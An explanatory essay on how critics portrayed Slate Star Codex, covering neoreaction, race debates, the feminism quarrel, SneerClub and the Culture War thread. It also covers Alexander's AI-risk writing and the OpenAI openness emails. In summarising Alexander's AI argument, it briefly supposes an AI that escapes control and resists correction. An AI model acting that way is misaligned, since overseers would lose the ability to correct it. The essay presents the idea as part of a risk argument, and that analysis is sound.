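# Critics' portrayals of Slate Star Codex and their effect on perceptions of rationalism and AI safety

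## The blog, its community and its link to concern about AI

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex, a blog about science, medicine, philosophy and politics, from February 2013 to June 2020. It became the best-known publication of the rationalist community, an internet subculture whose founder was among the earliest and most persistent people to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. From its first year the blog had critics, many on the left, who objected to Alexander's patience with reactionary and racial-hereditarian ideas, to some of his own opinions, and to the forums his readers built. Many people first encountered the case for worrying about AI through the blog, so its reputation might affect how outsiders judge that case.

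"Scott Alexander" is the author's first and middle name. He revealed his surname, Siskind, himself in January 2021 in *Still Alive*, the first post on Slate Star Codex's successor, Astral Codex Ten. *Still Alive* also explains the pen name. In the early 2010s he blogged under his full name, and an interviewer for a psychiatry training position found the blog and asked whether keeping one made him irresponsible. He didn't get a training position that year. He deleted the blog, started again under the shorter name, and found a job the next year. In June 2020 he also deleted Slate Star Codex, after a New York Times reporter told him that the paper would print his surname. The old posts were back online within weeks.

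Alexander recalled that as a new graduate he felt "sheer relief" on finding a few writers who seemed to think as he did. He most clearly remembered Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, and he wrote essays for LessWrong before he had a well-known site of his own. By 2020 Slate Star Codex held 1,557 posts, which fill more than nine thousand pages as an e-book. Many were book reviews or long surveys of medical research, and others were short stories or essays on why political arguments go wrong. In March 2020, for instance, he reviewed the studies on face masks and concluded that masks probably helped against COVID-19, when American health authorities were still advising otherwise. The posts on race, feminism and reactionary politics, which critics quote most, were a small part of the blog, though some were among the most widely discussed.

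It is hard to tell how many people read the blog. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* (2020), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and a friend and admirer of Alexander's, wrote of "tens of thousands" of readers and put the blog's best years at 2013 to 2016. His figure seems to be more an impression than a count. Alexander reported that 513,000 people read his notice announcing the blog's deletion, but that was one post during a press controversy, so the number is weak evidence of readership in an ordinary week.

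Who read the blog probably matters more than how many people did. Alexander wrote in his June 2020 notice that the Times reporter had planned a mostly positive piece about the blog as a "gathering place for people in tech". Journalists later wrote to him arguing that he was too influential to stay anonymous, and the reader they named most often was Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator after Graham and now runs OpenAI, has also praised the blog.

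### The movements around it

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its founding texts are the Sequences, his long series of essays on cognitive biases and on treating beliefs as probabilities to be revised with new evidence. Yudkowsky also wrote about the dangers of AI, and he hoped that people who reasoned more carefully would come to see them. The community is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area and holds meetups in many other cities. Many members have no particular interest in AI, but the community has discussed it from the beginning.

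Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its adherents give to malaria prevention and campaign for farm animals, and a growing share work on reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. The movement shares members and donors with the rationalists, and the blog helped connect the two groups. In 2017, Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists about how they had first heard of the movement. Slate Star Codex ranked fourth, behind personal contact, LessWrong and a catch-all category for other books and articles, and just ahead of 80,000 Hours, the movement's own careers organisation.

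Neoreaction is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian internet movement. Its two main writers are Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, and the British philosopher Nick Land. Yarvin holds that democracy has failed and that a state would do better under a single ruler with something like a chief executive's powers. Neoreactionaries were always a small minority among rationalists, but some argued on the same sites, including Slate Star Codex. Alexander published a book-length rebuttal of their views in 2013.

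"Human biodiversity" (HBD) is the name proponents give to the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Critics call the claim race science. It concerns the causes of differences in ability and behaviour, so it goes well beyond the uncontroversial point that some gene variants are more common in one population than in another. Some neoreactionaries hold this view, as do some people with no interest in neoreaction.

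Neoreaction and HBD are connected to AI risk socially, because for some years people discussed all three on the same few websites, often under the same posts. Neither has any logical bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A person could accept or reject both and still think that machines much cleverer than people would be hard to control.

### Bringing AI risk to general readers

Alexander took the main arguments about AI risk from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set them out at length, and put them into essays that people would read for pleasure. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is about situations in which competition leaves everyone worse off, and treats the race to build AI as the gravest example. He also wrote a question-and-answer introduction, the "Superintelligence FAQ". Other writers referred newcomers to it. *OpenAI makes humanity less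 safe*, for example, recommends the FAQ for a quick summary and Bostrom's book for the full treatment. Alexander has continued to write about AI risk, most visibly as a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*.

The best-documented case of Alexander's AI writing reaching powerful people involves a post from December 2015. OpenAI had just announced that it would be a non-profit laboratory and share its work with everyone. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Altman, had told an interviewer that AI would be safest in many hands, because the many well-meaning users would restrain the few bad ones. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) thought this missed the main danger. In his view, Musk and Altman had worried only about who would control a superhuman AI and had assumed that somebody could.

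He asked readers to picture a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will spend years on testing. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is bound to be faster, so the only hope is that the best people join Dr. Good and build a lead. If Dr. Good then publishes everything, the lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and skip the testing.

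The argument depends on two assumptions, both of which Alexander acknowledged. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence too quickly for anyone to adjust. The second is that AI is difficult to control, because programs do what their makers typed, which may not be what they meant, and a clever enough program might resist correction. He granted that if progress turned out slow and control easy, OpenAI's plan made sense, because openness would stop any one company from gaining too much power. But he thought extinction would be far worse than monopoly. He ended by hoping that the founders knew something he didn't.

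To show how easily selection can raise intelligence, Alexander mentioned in passing the writer Gregory Cochran's hypothesis that a few centuries of marriage customs had raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews by 15 points. He put it conditionally ("If you believe in..."), and his argument does not need it, since he had already made the point from human evolution. But the mention matters for the later quarrels because it puts the kind of claim that HBD writers discuss in a post about AI safety, where readers who came for either subject could find both.

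The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, republished Alexander's post on its site as a guest post. In a later article, the institute listed it alongside a paper by Bostrom among the year's main contributions on openness in AI.

### The OpenAI emails

On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after the post appeared, Demis Hassabis sent Musk an email that linked to it. Hassabis headed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and OpenAI's chief competitor. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the whole thread with the sender's name blacked out; Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) supplies the name from a court document.

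Hassabis congratulated Musk on a rocket landing and then turned to OpenAI. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might well make things worse. For the argument, he referred Musk to Alexander's post, which he assumed Musk had already seen, and said that "some of the more obvious points are well articulated" there. He added that there were other considerations and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

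Musk forwarded the message within minutes to Altman and to two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Sutskever answered in under an hour. He accurately summarised the post as arguing that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous. He added that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

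The exchange became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), he alleged that the company's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology. OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March with a post that quoted Sutskever's remark and Musk's "Yup" to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require giving the technology away. OpenAI published the email to support this argument, and the link to Slate Star Codex in it was incidental. Musk lost the case in 2026, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* records.

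The thread is good evidence that the head of one leading laboratory thought a Slate Star Codex post worth sharing with the founders of another, and that at least one of them engaged with its argument. But it offers little evidence that Alexander changed OpenAI's policy, because the founders already had the idea of limited openness. In the same compilation, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source in June 2015. In November, still before the post, he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders were also not general readers whom the blog had won over, since Musk had by then publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons. Nobody in the thread mentioned Alexander's politics or Cochran, or said anything about the blog beyond the argument in that one post.

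The emails gave Cade Metz, the Times reporter whose plans had led to the blog's deletion, a reason to think that scrutiny of Alexander had been justified. In March 2024 he discussed his reporting on the blog with a rationalist blogger, who published the conversation under the name ZMD as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Asked how printing the surname had served the public interest, Metz answered that Alexander was influential, and gave the blog's appearance in OpenAI's reply to Musk as a recent example. On this view, the blog's importance to people building AI made its other content matter more.

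### What "Slate Star Codex" can mean

Critics have used the name Slate Star Codex for at least three different things, so it is unclear what counts as being "on" the blog. Evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

The clearest evidence is Alexander's own writing, because anyone can read the posts and check whether a quotation is fair. The disputes are over what he meant and whether what he published matched what he believed.

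Alexander also decided who could stay in the comments, where his posts regularly drew hundreds of replies (*Should AI Be Open?* has 798). Under the rule he set in 2014, a comment had to be at least two of true, kind and necessary. He banned people for breaking that rule, but not merely for holding reactionary or hereditarian views. Critics can reasonably blame him for that choice without attributing the commenters' opinions to him, and disowning those opinions does not answer the criticism.

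People other than Alexander also ran forums that carried the blog's name or descended from it. The largest was r/slatestarcodex, a discussion board on Reddit. Its weekly Culture War thread, for political disputes, closed in early 2019 and continued on a separate forum called The Motte. Another forum, Data Secrets Lox, takes its name from an anagram of "Slate Star Codex". Alexander's distance from these forums varied. For example, he did not moderate Data Secrets Lox, but while his own blog was dormant in 2020 he sent readers there and praised it for keeping up the tradition of his open comment threads.

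## First criticisms, 2013 to 2018: neoreaction, feminism and race

Slate Star Codex was a few weeks old when Alexander published the post that first linked it with neoreaction. In *Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell* (2013), dated 3 March, he explained that he kept reading posts by very clever people who called themselves reactionaries, and that none of them would write a summary of their beliefs. He had wanted to argue against them for some time but had no fixed target, so he wrote the summary himself, as charitably as he could, and promised a rebuttal. He warned that anyone who read it and accused him of holding the views would "fail at reading comprehension forever".

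### The summary and the rebuttal

The summary begins with the argument that readers should discount what universities teach on taboo subjects, above all race, because every society has thought itself the best yet and punishes some opinions. According to this argument, a critic in a liberal democracy who demands more of what society is already doing gets a professorship, while one who wants to reverse direction loses his job. Alexander compares a sociology department whose stated mission is to fight racism with a drug company's laboratory whose mission is to prove that the company's drugs have no side effects.

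The post then compares past and present. It attributes the gains in wealth and health to technology, and argues that crime and schooling have become worse despite it. Later parts recommend pressing immigrants to assimilate, restricting immigration from cultures with very different values, reconsidering colonial rule, and flogging criminals instead of imprisoning them.

The part on race offers three explanations of why some groups do better than others: their circumstances (including oppression), their culture and their biology. Alexander argues against oppression as the explanation and in favour of culture. He says that the biological explanation creeps him out even to describe, and he sets it aside "by fiat". But first he says that people who dismiss it out of hand do it a disservice, links to a defence of it that he calls "extraordinarily impressive", and asks readers to send him rebuttals.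 It is hard to tell whether he is speaking for himself here, because much of the post is written in what he calls his "Reactionary Hat". But the discomfort and the request for rebuttals are plainly his own, so the praise probably is too. Critics therefore have a better case when they quote this passage as Alexander's opinion than when they quote the post at large, where their case is poor.

The rebuttal took more than seven months. Alexander opened *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) by worrying that he had done "too good a job" of steelmanning the reactionaries, or presenting their position in its strongest form. This time he would attack what they really said, drawing mostly on Yarvin and on Michael Anissimov, a blogger who favoured something like feudal monarchy. Anissimov had written that modern society was in severe decline, citing crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness among the symptoms.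 Alexander replied that if progressive politics had been ruining the West since the French Revolution, the damage should appear as a long trend in most Western countries, not just a bad decade in one of them.

Most of the symptoms did not appear in the statistics. The American suicide rate fell by about 20% between 1960 and 2002, and the British rate had peaked in 1905. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long-term data.

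The two posts are easiest to compare on crime, because both quote the same Victorian author boasting that life and property had never been so safe. In March, Alexander set the boast beside a chart of recorded offences and suggested that British crime had multiplied by a hundred. In October, he explained that such charts mislead because more police means more reports and Parliament keeps changing what counts as an offence. He compared murder rates, since murder is harder to overlook or redefine, and found between one and two murders a year per 100,000 people in Victorian England, against 1.2 in modern Britain.

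That refutes the hundredfold rise, but it doesn't quite settle the argument. According to the history Alexander quotes, the murder rate fell to about one per 100,000 by the end of the 1880s and lower still after 1900, so the late Victorians may have been slightly safer than Britons are now. A commenter on the blog Isegoria (2013), which collected reactionaries' replies, pressed this point and added that modern surgery saves many victims who would once have died, which makes today's murder rate look better than it should. Alexander had answered the medical objection for the United States, where serious assaults had halved in twenty years, but that comparison doesn't cover the nineteenth century.

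Reactionaries mainly replied that Alexander had picked the wrong target. Isegoria quoted the reactionary blogger Foseti, who thought the March summary was faithful but the October rebuttal was not. Foseti wrote that reactionaries believed better technology was hiding a decline in nearly everything else, not that everything was getting worse. Another commenter objected that no statistic could count against such a claim and asked what evidence would, but nobody in the thread gave an answer that satisfied him. In March 2014 Alexander added a note to the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed all of it, that the section on decline was weaker than it should be, and that he had unfairly treated all reactionaries as followers of Anissimov.

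Meanwhile the neoreactionaries had adopted the summary. In January 2014 one of them, Bryce Laliberte, published a reading list for newcomers, the *Neoreactionary Canon*. Its four "Major Works" include Alexander's summary, Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* and a book-length series by Yarvin, but the rebuttal is not on the list. Anissimov, whom Alexander had spent much of the FAQ attacking, republished the list a week later with his general endorsement.

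Readers disagreed about the summary and the FAQ. Admirers thought the two posts did what intellectuals are supposed to do, which is to understand a view fully and then refute it. In *Not the critic who counts*, Aaronson mocked the inference that people who engage with neoreactionaries to rebut them must secretly be neoreactionaries. Critics thought the summary was stronger than the rebuttal. Elizabeth Sandifer, a cultural critic who wrote a book about neoreaction, complained in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) that the summary was sweeping and sympathetic, while the FAQ got lost in tiny details and had no large argument of its own. The blogger Jonathan Korman (2024), in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex*, called the writing "dangerously credulous about far right ideas".

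Sandifer's description of the two posts is fair, though a refutation of claims about crime rates may not need to be sweeping. The main disagreement is over whether more readers came away better able to argue against neoreaction or more interested in it, which nobody measured. Laliberte's list shows that neoreactionaries expected the summary to help them with newcomers, but not that it did. Critics became more confident in their reading in 2021, when an email surfaced in which Alexander had given a friend his private reasons for writing about the movement.

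### The case for civility

Alexander wrote his fullest defence of arguing politely with people whose views are widely condemned in February 2014. He had debunked false statistics about rape from an article his friends were sharing. An acquaintance on Facebook, whom he later called "Andrew Cord", said this was exactly what was wrong with him. Cord thought it a waste of effort to absorb evil people's worldviews and then debate them with statistics and cost-benefit analyses. He saw politics as a war in which each side uses whatever weapons it has.

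*In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014) first replies by following Cord's reasoning to its consequences. If a good cause justifies lies, Alexander could spread lies about Cord, since he thinks Cord's methods harm society. It is also unclear why anyone who believes in total war should stop at lying and not use nail bombs.

Alexander's positive argument is about truces. Catholics and Protestants agreed to stop killing each other, and later to stop using the law against each other. Both sides gained each time, although each gave up a weapon it thought it was using for good. Alexander wanted to extend the truce to lies, insults and harassment. No government could enforce such an agreement, so he suggested two other ways it might last. First, people who cooperate seek each other out, and their communities are pleasant enough that outsiders accept the rules in order to join.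 Second, societies inherit habits of restraint and maintain them by punishing the occasional cheat. He called this second mechanism "divine grace" and admitted he couldn't explain it.

He also argued for restraint on the grounds that one's beliefs may be wrong. When he was younger, he thought being transgender was a foolish idea. Because he was a liberal, he left transgender people alone and objected when others harassed them, so he had done little harm by the time he changed his mind. Someone with the same mistaken belief and Cord's principles would have done a great deal of harm.

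Alexander anticipated two objections about inequality. The first was that the same rules should not bind the oppressed and the privileged. He answered that every group thinks it deserves an exemption, and that the truce collapses once one group gets it. The second was that a pleasant "walled garden" for debate abandons everyone outside it to racism and sexism. He answered that such gardens grow, and that liberal societies had become steadily more tolerant over several centuries. He quoted Yarvin, who hated this trend, as evidence of it. He conceded that non-violence had failed against the Nazis and that his approach only works in a society that is already fairly civilised.

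These answers work well against the lying and harassment that Cord had defended. They work less well against the complaint that courtesy is not neutral when people are debating whether some of those present are the equals of others. A rule about manners does not limit what people may argue, so one commenter can calmly maintain that black people are on average less intelligent for genetic reasons. A black reader has to answer with equal calm, week after week, or leave, and if he loses his temper he is the one who has broken the rule. Even when the moderator is perfectly fair, this burden falls only on one side.

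The essay's closest thing to an answer is a promise about research into sex differences, which some feminists wanted to stigmatise. Alexander wrote that, whatever the researchers found, he and other liberals would "fight tooth and nail" against anyone who used it to deny people's basic dignity. That is a real commitment, but it protects people's rights rather than their comfort in the discussion, and it offers little to a reader who has already left. The essay also assumes that communities like his had excluded Nazis, but neoreactionaries, some of whom wanted an ethnically defined state, were taking part and arguing politely. A defender can reply that banning them would have taught nobody why they were wrong, and that the readers most tempted by such ideas most need to see them answered. The strength of this defence depends on how often somebody did answer them.

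The essay mattered within the community. In a New Yorker profile, Lewis-Kraus (2020) credited Alexander with doing more than anyone to define the rationalists' social norms, including an "almost fastidious" civility. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander admitted that he spent far too much time on the latest outrage, and that he lacked the mathematics for the work on decision theory and machine learning that he thought really important. He argued, in what he conceded was an after-the-fact defence, that arguing about controversial things trains people to reason, much as a thousand bouts train a fighter.

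### "Untitled"

Alexander did not always keep to his own standard, and his best-known lapse concerned feminism. On 14 December 2014 Aaronson left a long comment on his own blog during a discussion of sexual harassment at MIT, where he taught. He wrote that from the age of 12 until his mid-twenties he had been terrified that any sign of interest in a woman would make him a harasser. He said he had thought constantly of suicide and had begged a psychiatrist for drugs that would chemically castrate him. He still agreed with "97%" of feminism, he wrote, but could not recognise his own youth in the phrase "male privilege". He also wrote that no woman owes male nerds anything.

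Some feminist bloggers criticized the comment. *The shy and nerdy persuasion* (2014) objected that it was all about what Aaronson wanted from his female classmates, with little about what they might have needed to feel safe. The journalist Amanda Marcotte, who was much harsher, read the comment as a complaint that beautiful women would not sleep with him on demand, and paraphrased him as expecting them to mop his brow and bring him beer.

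In *On Nerd Entitlement* (2014), Laurie Penny took Aaronson's pain seriously and described a similar adolescence, but distinguished such pain from structural oppression. The version reprinted in The New Republic blamed patriarchy, not feminism, for the misery of shy boys. *If only we were all robots…* (2014) drew on Penny to explain the difference between pain and oppression, arguing that nerdy girls suffer as nerdy boys do, but the boys grow up into a world that rewards them.

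In *Links 12/14* (2014), Alexander had recommended Aaronson's comment, calling it "extremely moving". On 1 January 2015 he published *Untitled* (2015), a very long and angry defence of his friend. He answered Marcotte mostly with ridicule but gave Penny more credit, writing that Penny's article was unfair to Aaronson but at least treated him as a human being. Penny had said that feminism has no place for shame as a weapon. Alexander replied that he saw feminists use it every day, and that people who mocked nerds as fat, unwashed virgins were "always, always, ALWAYS" self-described feminists. He printed a row of cartoons of repulsive nerds, then revealed that three of them were neo-Nazi caricatures of Jews.

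His examples show that some feminists wrote cruelly about nerds, but they don't justify "always", since plenty of people who have never read any feminism make the same jokes. He had also asked for charity towards opponents, yet here he judged a movement by its nastiest members. He seems to have partly agreed with this criticism. He later added a note calling the post the most controversial he had written in ten years of blogging, and said that he had written it in anger and stood by "a lot of it". If anyone had been sent there to learn what his blog was really about, he asked them to read something else. The request suggests that critics were already treating *Untitled* as representative of the whole blog.

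Marcotte and Penny wrote before *Untitled* appeared, so they were responding to Aaronson, not Alexander. Penny's distinction still applies to *Untitled*, which documents suffering and insult at length, because Penny had already acknowledged both. The two sides were to some extent discussing different periods of a man's life. Joseph Reagle, a scholar of online culture, later argued in *Nerd vs. bro* that geeks can be both wretched and privileged, because many feel inferior while growing up, then succeed and come to see their oddness as a sign of superior judgment.

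Aaronson was more conciliatory than his defender. In *What I believe* he thanked Penny for a compassionate reply and recommended it as a model of how to change minds. In *How can we fight online shaming campaigns?* he wrote that a women's reading group at MIT had invited him to dinner and that Penny had joined the discussion at his suggestion. He took this as proof that Marcotte did not speak for all feminists.

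### RationalWiki

RationalWiki gathered these quarrels on one page for readers who looked Alexander up. Volunteers write the site, which began in 2007 as a response to the right-wing encyclopedia Conservapedia and covers pseudoscience, cranks and the far right in a mocking tone. Despite its name, it is not a rationalist project, and its editors have been among the rationalist community's most persistent critics. Korman mistakenly describes it as the community's own index.

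As of 2021, RationalWiki's article *Scott Alexander* was more mixed than the site's reputation suggests. It described the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* as "generally regarded as the definitive takedown of neoreaction" and credited Alexander with defending trigger warnings and acknowledging that discrimination has large economic costs. It also relayed criticism from the Iranian secularist Kaveh Mousavi, who shared some of Alexander's dislike of bad social-justice arguments but accused him of treating social-justice advocates and social conservatives as equivalent and of playing down discrimination in the West.

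On feminism, the article collects Alexander's most hostile phrases, such as a reference to "the sane 30%-or-so of feminists". It also connects him with James Damore, the Google engineer who argued in a 2017 memo that differences in interests and abilities partly explain why fewer women work in technology. According to the article, Alexander's fans noticed that the memo largely restated one of his posts. The memo probably did not borrow from that post, since it dates from July 2017 and the post from 1 August. But Alexander clearly sympathised with Damore. The article quotes a comment in which he expressed "huge respect" for the attempt and called it doomed.

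The article is harshest on race, and not always careful. It says that Alexander considers Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a close ideological ally. The passage it relies on, which Korman quotes, is about poverty policy. Alexander wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared his position on it, and that neither he nor Murray would reduce all class differences to heredity. Korman thinks that taking Murray seriously at all was a catastrophic misjudgment, but accepts that the passage does not directly support Murray's views on race. The article's claim that Alexander favours eugenics has better support. In another passage Korman quotes, Alexander wrote that he likes both eugenics and a basic income, though he worries that paying people only if they agree to sterilisation comes too close to coercion.

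Several parts of the article can be dated by the events they mention. Editors must have added the Damore material after the summer of 2017, the account of the Culture War thread's removal after early 2019, and the 2014 email after February 2021. Nearly all these datable additions are hostile, while the praise mostly concerns posts from 2013 to 2015. The article also criticizes Alexander's readers, describing the comment section and the subreddit as more extreme than he is on race. It makes the complaint about courtesy most sharply when it jokes that users there could get a day's ban for objecting to racism.

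The article also has a section on AI risk, which makes no use of neoreaction. It objects that Alexander and most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded to work on the problem, were not AI researchers. It also cites an AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, who argued that a machine that badly misread humanity's goals would not deserve to be called intelligent. The article notes that Alexander had compiled a list of accomplished AI researchers who were worried about the risk. That list made the argument from credentials weak even then, but the argument is about AI, and readers can assess it without an opinion on Alexander's politics.

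### "Neoreaction a Basilisk"

Sandifer went further and put AI and reactionary politics into one book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, for which she raised money on Kickstarter in the spring of 2016. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, so merely hearing the idea would put a person in danger. Yudkowsky angrily shut the discussion down, which made the idea famous. Sandifer acknowledged that few people had been frightened and that Yudkowsky did not believe in the basilisk.

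Her three main subjects are Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land. In the essay *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she defended grouping them, mostly by tracing who knew, read and funded whom. Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky became known, and had written about Yudkowsky with what she saw as the passion of a former believer. The investor Peter Thiel had funded both men. Anissimov's blog was called More Right, a play on LessWrong. Alexander, whom Yudkowsky had influenced, wrote the two 2013 posts and then appeared as "Alex Scott" in a horror novella by Land. Former members of LessWrong had also told her that a significant part of the community was openly neoreactionary, and that a larger part was willing to listen.

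These links establish a shared milieu but not a shared doctrine, and Sandifer did not claim otherwise. She wrote "with absolute explicitness" that Yudkowsky was not a neoreactionary and was hostile to the movement's worst beliefs, and she called him one of the book's good guys. She pointed out that the book also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon without implying that Land is black. She was more generous to Yudkowsky than her reputation among rationalists would suggest, though not to his work; she called him a "crackpot" with no significant achievements in AI, and cited a charity evaluator's judgment that donations to his institute would probably harm its own cause. *The Silicon Ideology*, another left-wing essay on neoreaction, was blunter about the movement's politics and classed it as a neo-fascist ideology.

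Rationalists answered that pairing Yudkowsky with neoreaction was itself damaging. Yudkowsky raised this worry as soon as news of the book spread, and Sandifer wrote her essay partly for his sake. The loudest complaints came from a blogger called nydwracu, who was active in both circles and whom Sandifer called a white nationalist, a label he laughed off. He replied under her essay that the book would feed a false story about Yudkowsky and neoreaction even if it contained nothing but pictures of Teletubbies. His own presence in both groups was one of her examples, which made him an awkward person to argue this, but the argument doesn't depend on him. Many more people hear about a book than read it, and they hear the title and the names first. LessWrong's own page on criticism of the community has a milder version of the reply, which is that Yudkowsky and Alexander both explicitly rejected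 neoreaction and critics still associate them with it.

One exchange in the comments shows how the association could reach someone with no stake in the quarrel. A reader who wanted to write science fiction about AI said that the essay had led to RationalWiki's page on Roko's basilisk, which the reader found hilarious, and from there to a great deal about AI that was new to the reader. Another commenter warned that LessWrong's ideas had almost nothing to do with real AI, and that real AI researchers "punch walls" when anybody mentions MIRI. The reader promised to keep that in mind. This is a single case, and the warning was about expertise, not race or monarchy. But the reader first encountered the argument about dangerous AI as a joke, in 2016, through a critic's essay on neoreaction.

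## The Culture War thread and The Motte, 2015 to 2026

Critics who thought Alexander's readers were more extreme than he was came to rely on the weekly Culture War thread on r/slatestarcodex as evidence. Alexander had not started the thread, rarely read it and barely moderated it. But it carried his blog's name, and as he grew more careful about his own writing, more of the complaints he received were about the thread.

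### One thread for politics

A reader of the blog created the subreddit to discuss Alexander's posts and related subjects, and volunteers moderated it. Arguments about Trump, race and gender soon began to crowd out discussion of psychiatry and cognitive science. The moderators confined those arguments to a single weekly thread so that other readers could avoid them.

Alexander, an honorary moderator of the subreddit, described what happened next in *RIP Culture War Thread*, published on Slate Star Codex in February 2019. The rest of the subreddit returned to its old subjects, as the moderators had hoped, but the political arguments grew, probably because people who enjoyed them now knew where to find each other. The thread soon drew thousands of comments a week, some from people elsewhere on Reddit who had never heard of the blog. It developed its own regulars and norms and ran for about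 three years.

Six volunteers removed spam, slurs and abuse, and one of them compiled the best comments in a semi-regular digest. Participants argued about the socialist case for and against open borders, carbon taxes in Washington State, and how the medieval Rule of St Benedict might inform modern codes of conduct. Alexander published several testimonials, including one from a left-leaning participant who had passed on what he learned there to several dozen friends sympathetic to social justice. Admirers also acknowledged the thread's faults, and one described it as full of "full-time opinionated idiots squabbling". Alexander chose the testimonials himself, so they mainly show what the thread offered to people who liked it.

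### SneerClub

The thread's harshest critics gathered on another subreddit, SneerClub, which exists to mock rationalists, though the thread was not its first target. In an early discussion preserved in *r/SneerClub archives*, a newcomer asked where the group had come from. One member answered that Yudkowsky and LessWrong had kept turning up on several subreddits that make fun of bad scholarship, and that SneerClub gave this material one home. Another, a former psychology student, complained that Yudkowsky took established ideas from cognitive psychology, watered them down and gave them new names. This member had at first dismissed LessWrong's "Skynet stuff" about AI as harmless eccentricity, but later decided that the site existed to recruit for organisations that cared about it. So some members scorned worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the thread.

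As r/slatestarcodex grew, SneerClub paid it more attention and began to attract former readers of the blog, whom members called refugees. One member wrote that rationalist discussion mostly ranged from "Nazi to Nazi-curious". Another argued, more carefully, that much of Slate Star Codex takes some premise as obvious and reasons from it, competently and with sources, to a reactionary conclusion. This member thought the mistake was usually in the premise, for instance that some races are cleverer than others, and that a reader admiring the reasoning might not notice it. A third admitted that any forum devoted to mocking a group will attract people who are hostile by temperament.

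Aaronson, a frequent target of SneerClub, used to read it for hours every week. In February 2019 he announced in *De-sneering my life* that he had stopped, and said its members had adopted bad faith as a principle. The comments under his post are more informative, because several former participants in the Culture War thread explained there why they now preferred SneerClub. One of them distinguished the refugees from the thread, who were harsh about Alexander but did not hate him, from an older core of members, whom the commenter called trolls.

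Some of the critics were also close to one another. In *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains traced the online career of David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who was RationalWiki's system administrator, a SneerClub regular, and a researcher and copy-editor for Sandifer's book on neoreaction. TracingWoodgrains had been an enthusiastic participant in the thread and warned readers that he had strong opinions. He interpreted Gerard's hostility as that of a spurned lover, because Gerard had posted on LessWrong, mostly amiably, for about four years. This interpretation is a guess about Gerard's motives, but the editing records TracingWoodgrains cited are public.

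According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard added to Wikipedia's article on LessWrong a survey in which fewer than 2% of members called themselves neoreactionaries, then later deleted the survey and gave the neoreaction connection its own section. Gerard declined to comment for TracingWoodgrains's article, but on Wikipedia he had defended the section as following reliable sources. If TracingWoodgrains is right, a reader who consulted Wikipedia, RationalWiki and Sandifer would have found three sources in agreement without knowing that Gerard had worked on all of them.

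### Testing the charge

The usual charge, according to Alexander, was that homophobic, transphobic, alt-right neo-Nazis dominated the thread or were the only people on it. The alt-right was a loose online movement of white nationalists and their allies that became prominent around the 2016 election. Alexander responded with results from his blog's annual survey, in which readers had said whether they took part in the thread. Of the participants, 51% placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. Only about 14% viewed Trump even somewhat favourably, when his approval rating among Americans was around 40%.

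Some of his other figures were less reassuring. Seven per cent called themselves alt-right, 13% were against homosexuality, 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. Few on the right were ordinary conservatives. More were libertarians or neoreactionaries, although the survey had defined neoreaction fairly mildly, with Singapore as the model. Alexander also conceded that milder versions of the offensive views were more popular, including the belief that there could be genetic differences between races. He wrote that some of these groups were there "in droves".

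The survey is good evidence against the charge as he stated it, since a forum where half the members are on the left and one in seven likes Trump is not made up of neo-Nazis. But it was a survey of the blog's readers, and by his own account some of the thread's participants had never heard of the blog. Those people were the least likely to fill it in, and nobody knows what their politics were.

When somebody challenged Alexander to show that the thread was not right-wing, he also checked it directly by picking ten comments at random. He judged four to be neutral, three left-wing or liberal, and three conservative. Ten comments are far too few to measure the thread's political balance. At the usual 95% level of confidence, three in ten is compatible with a true conservative share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the same range applies to the left-wing share. To estimate either share to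 within five percentage points, he would have needed roughly 320 comments, which the thread produced in well under a week.

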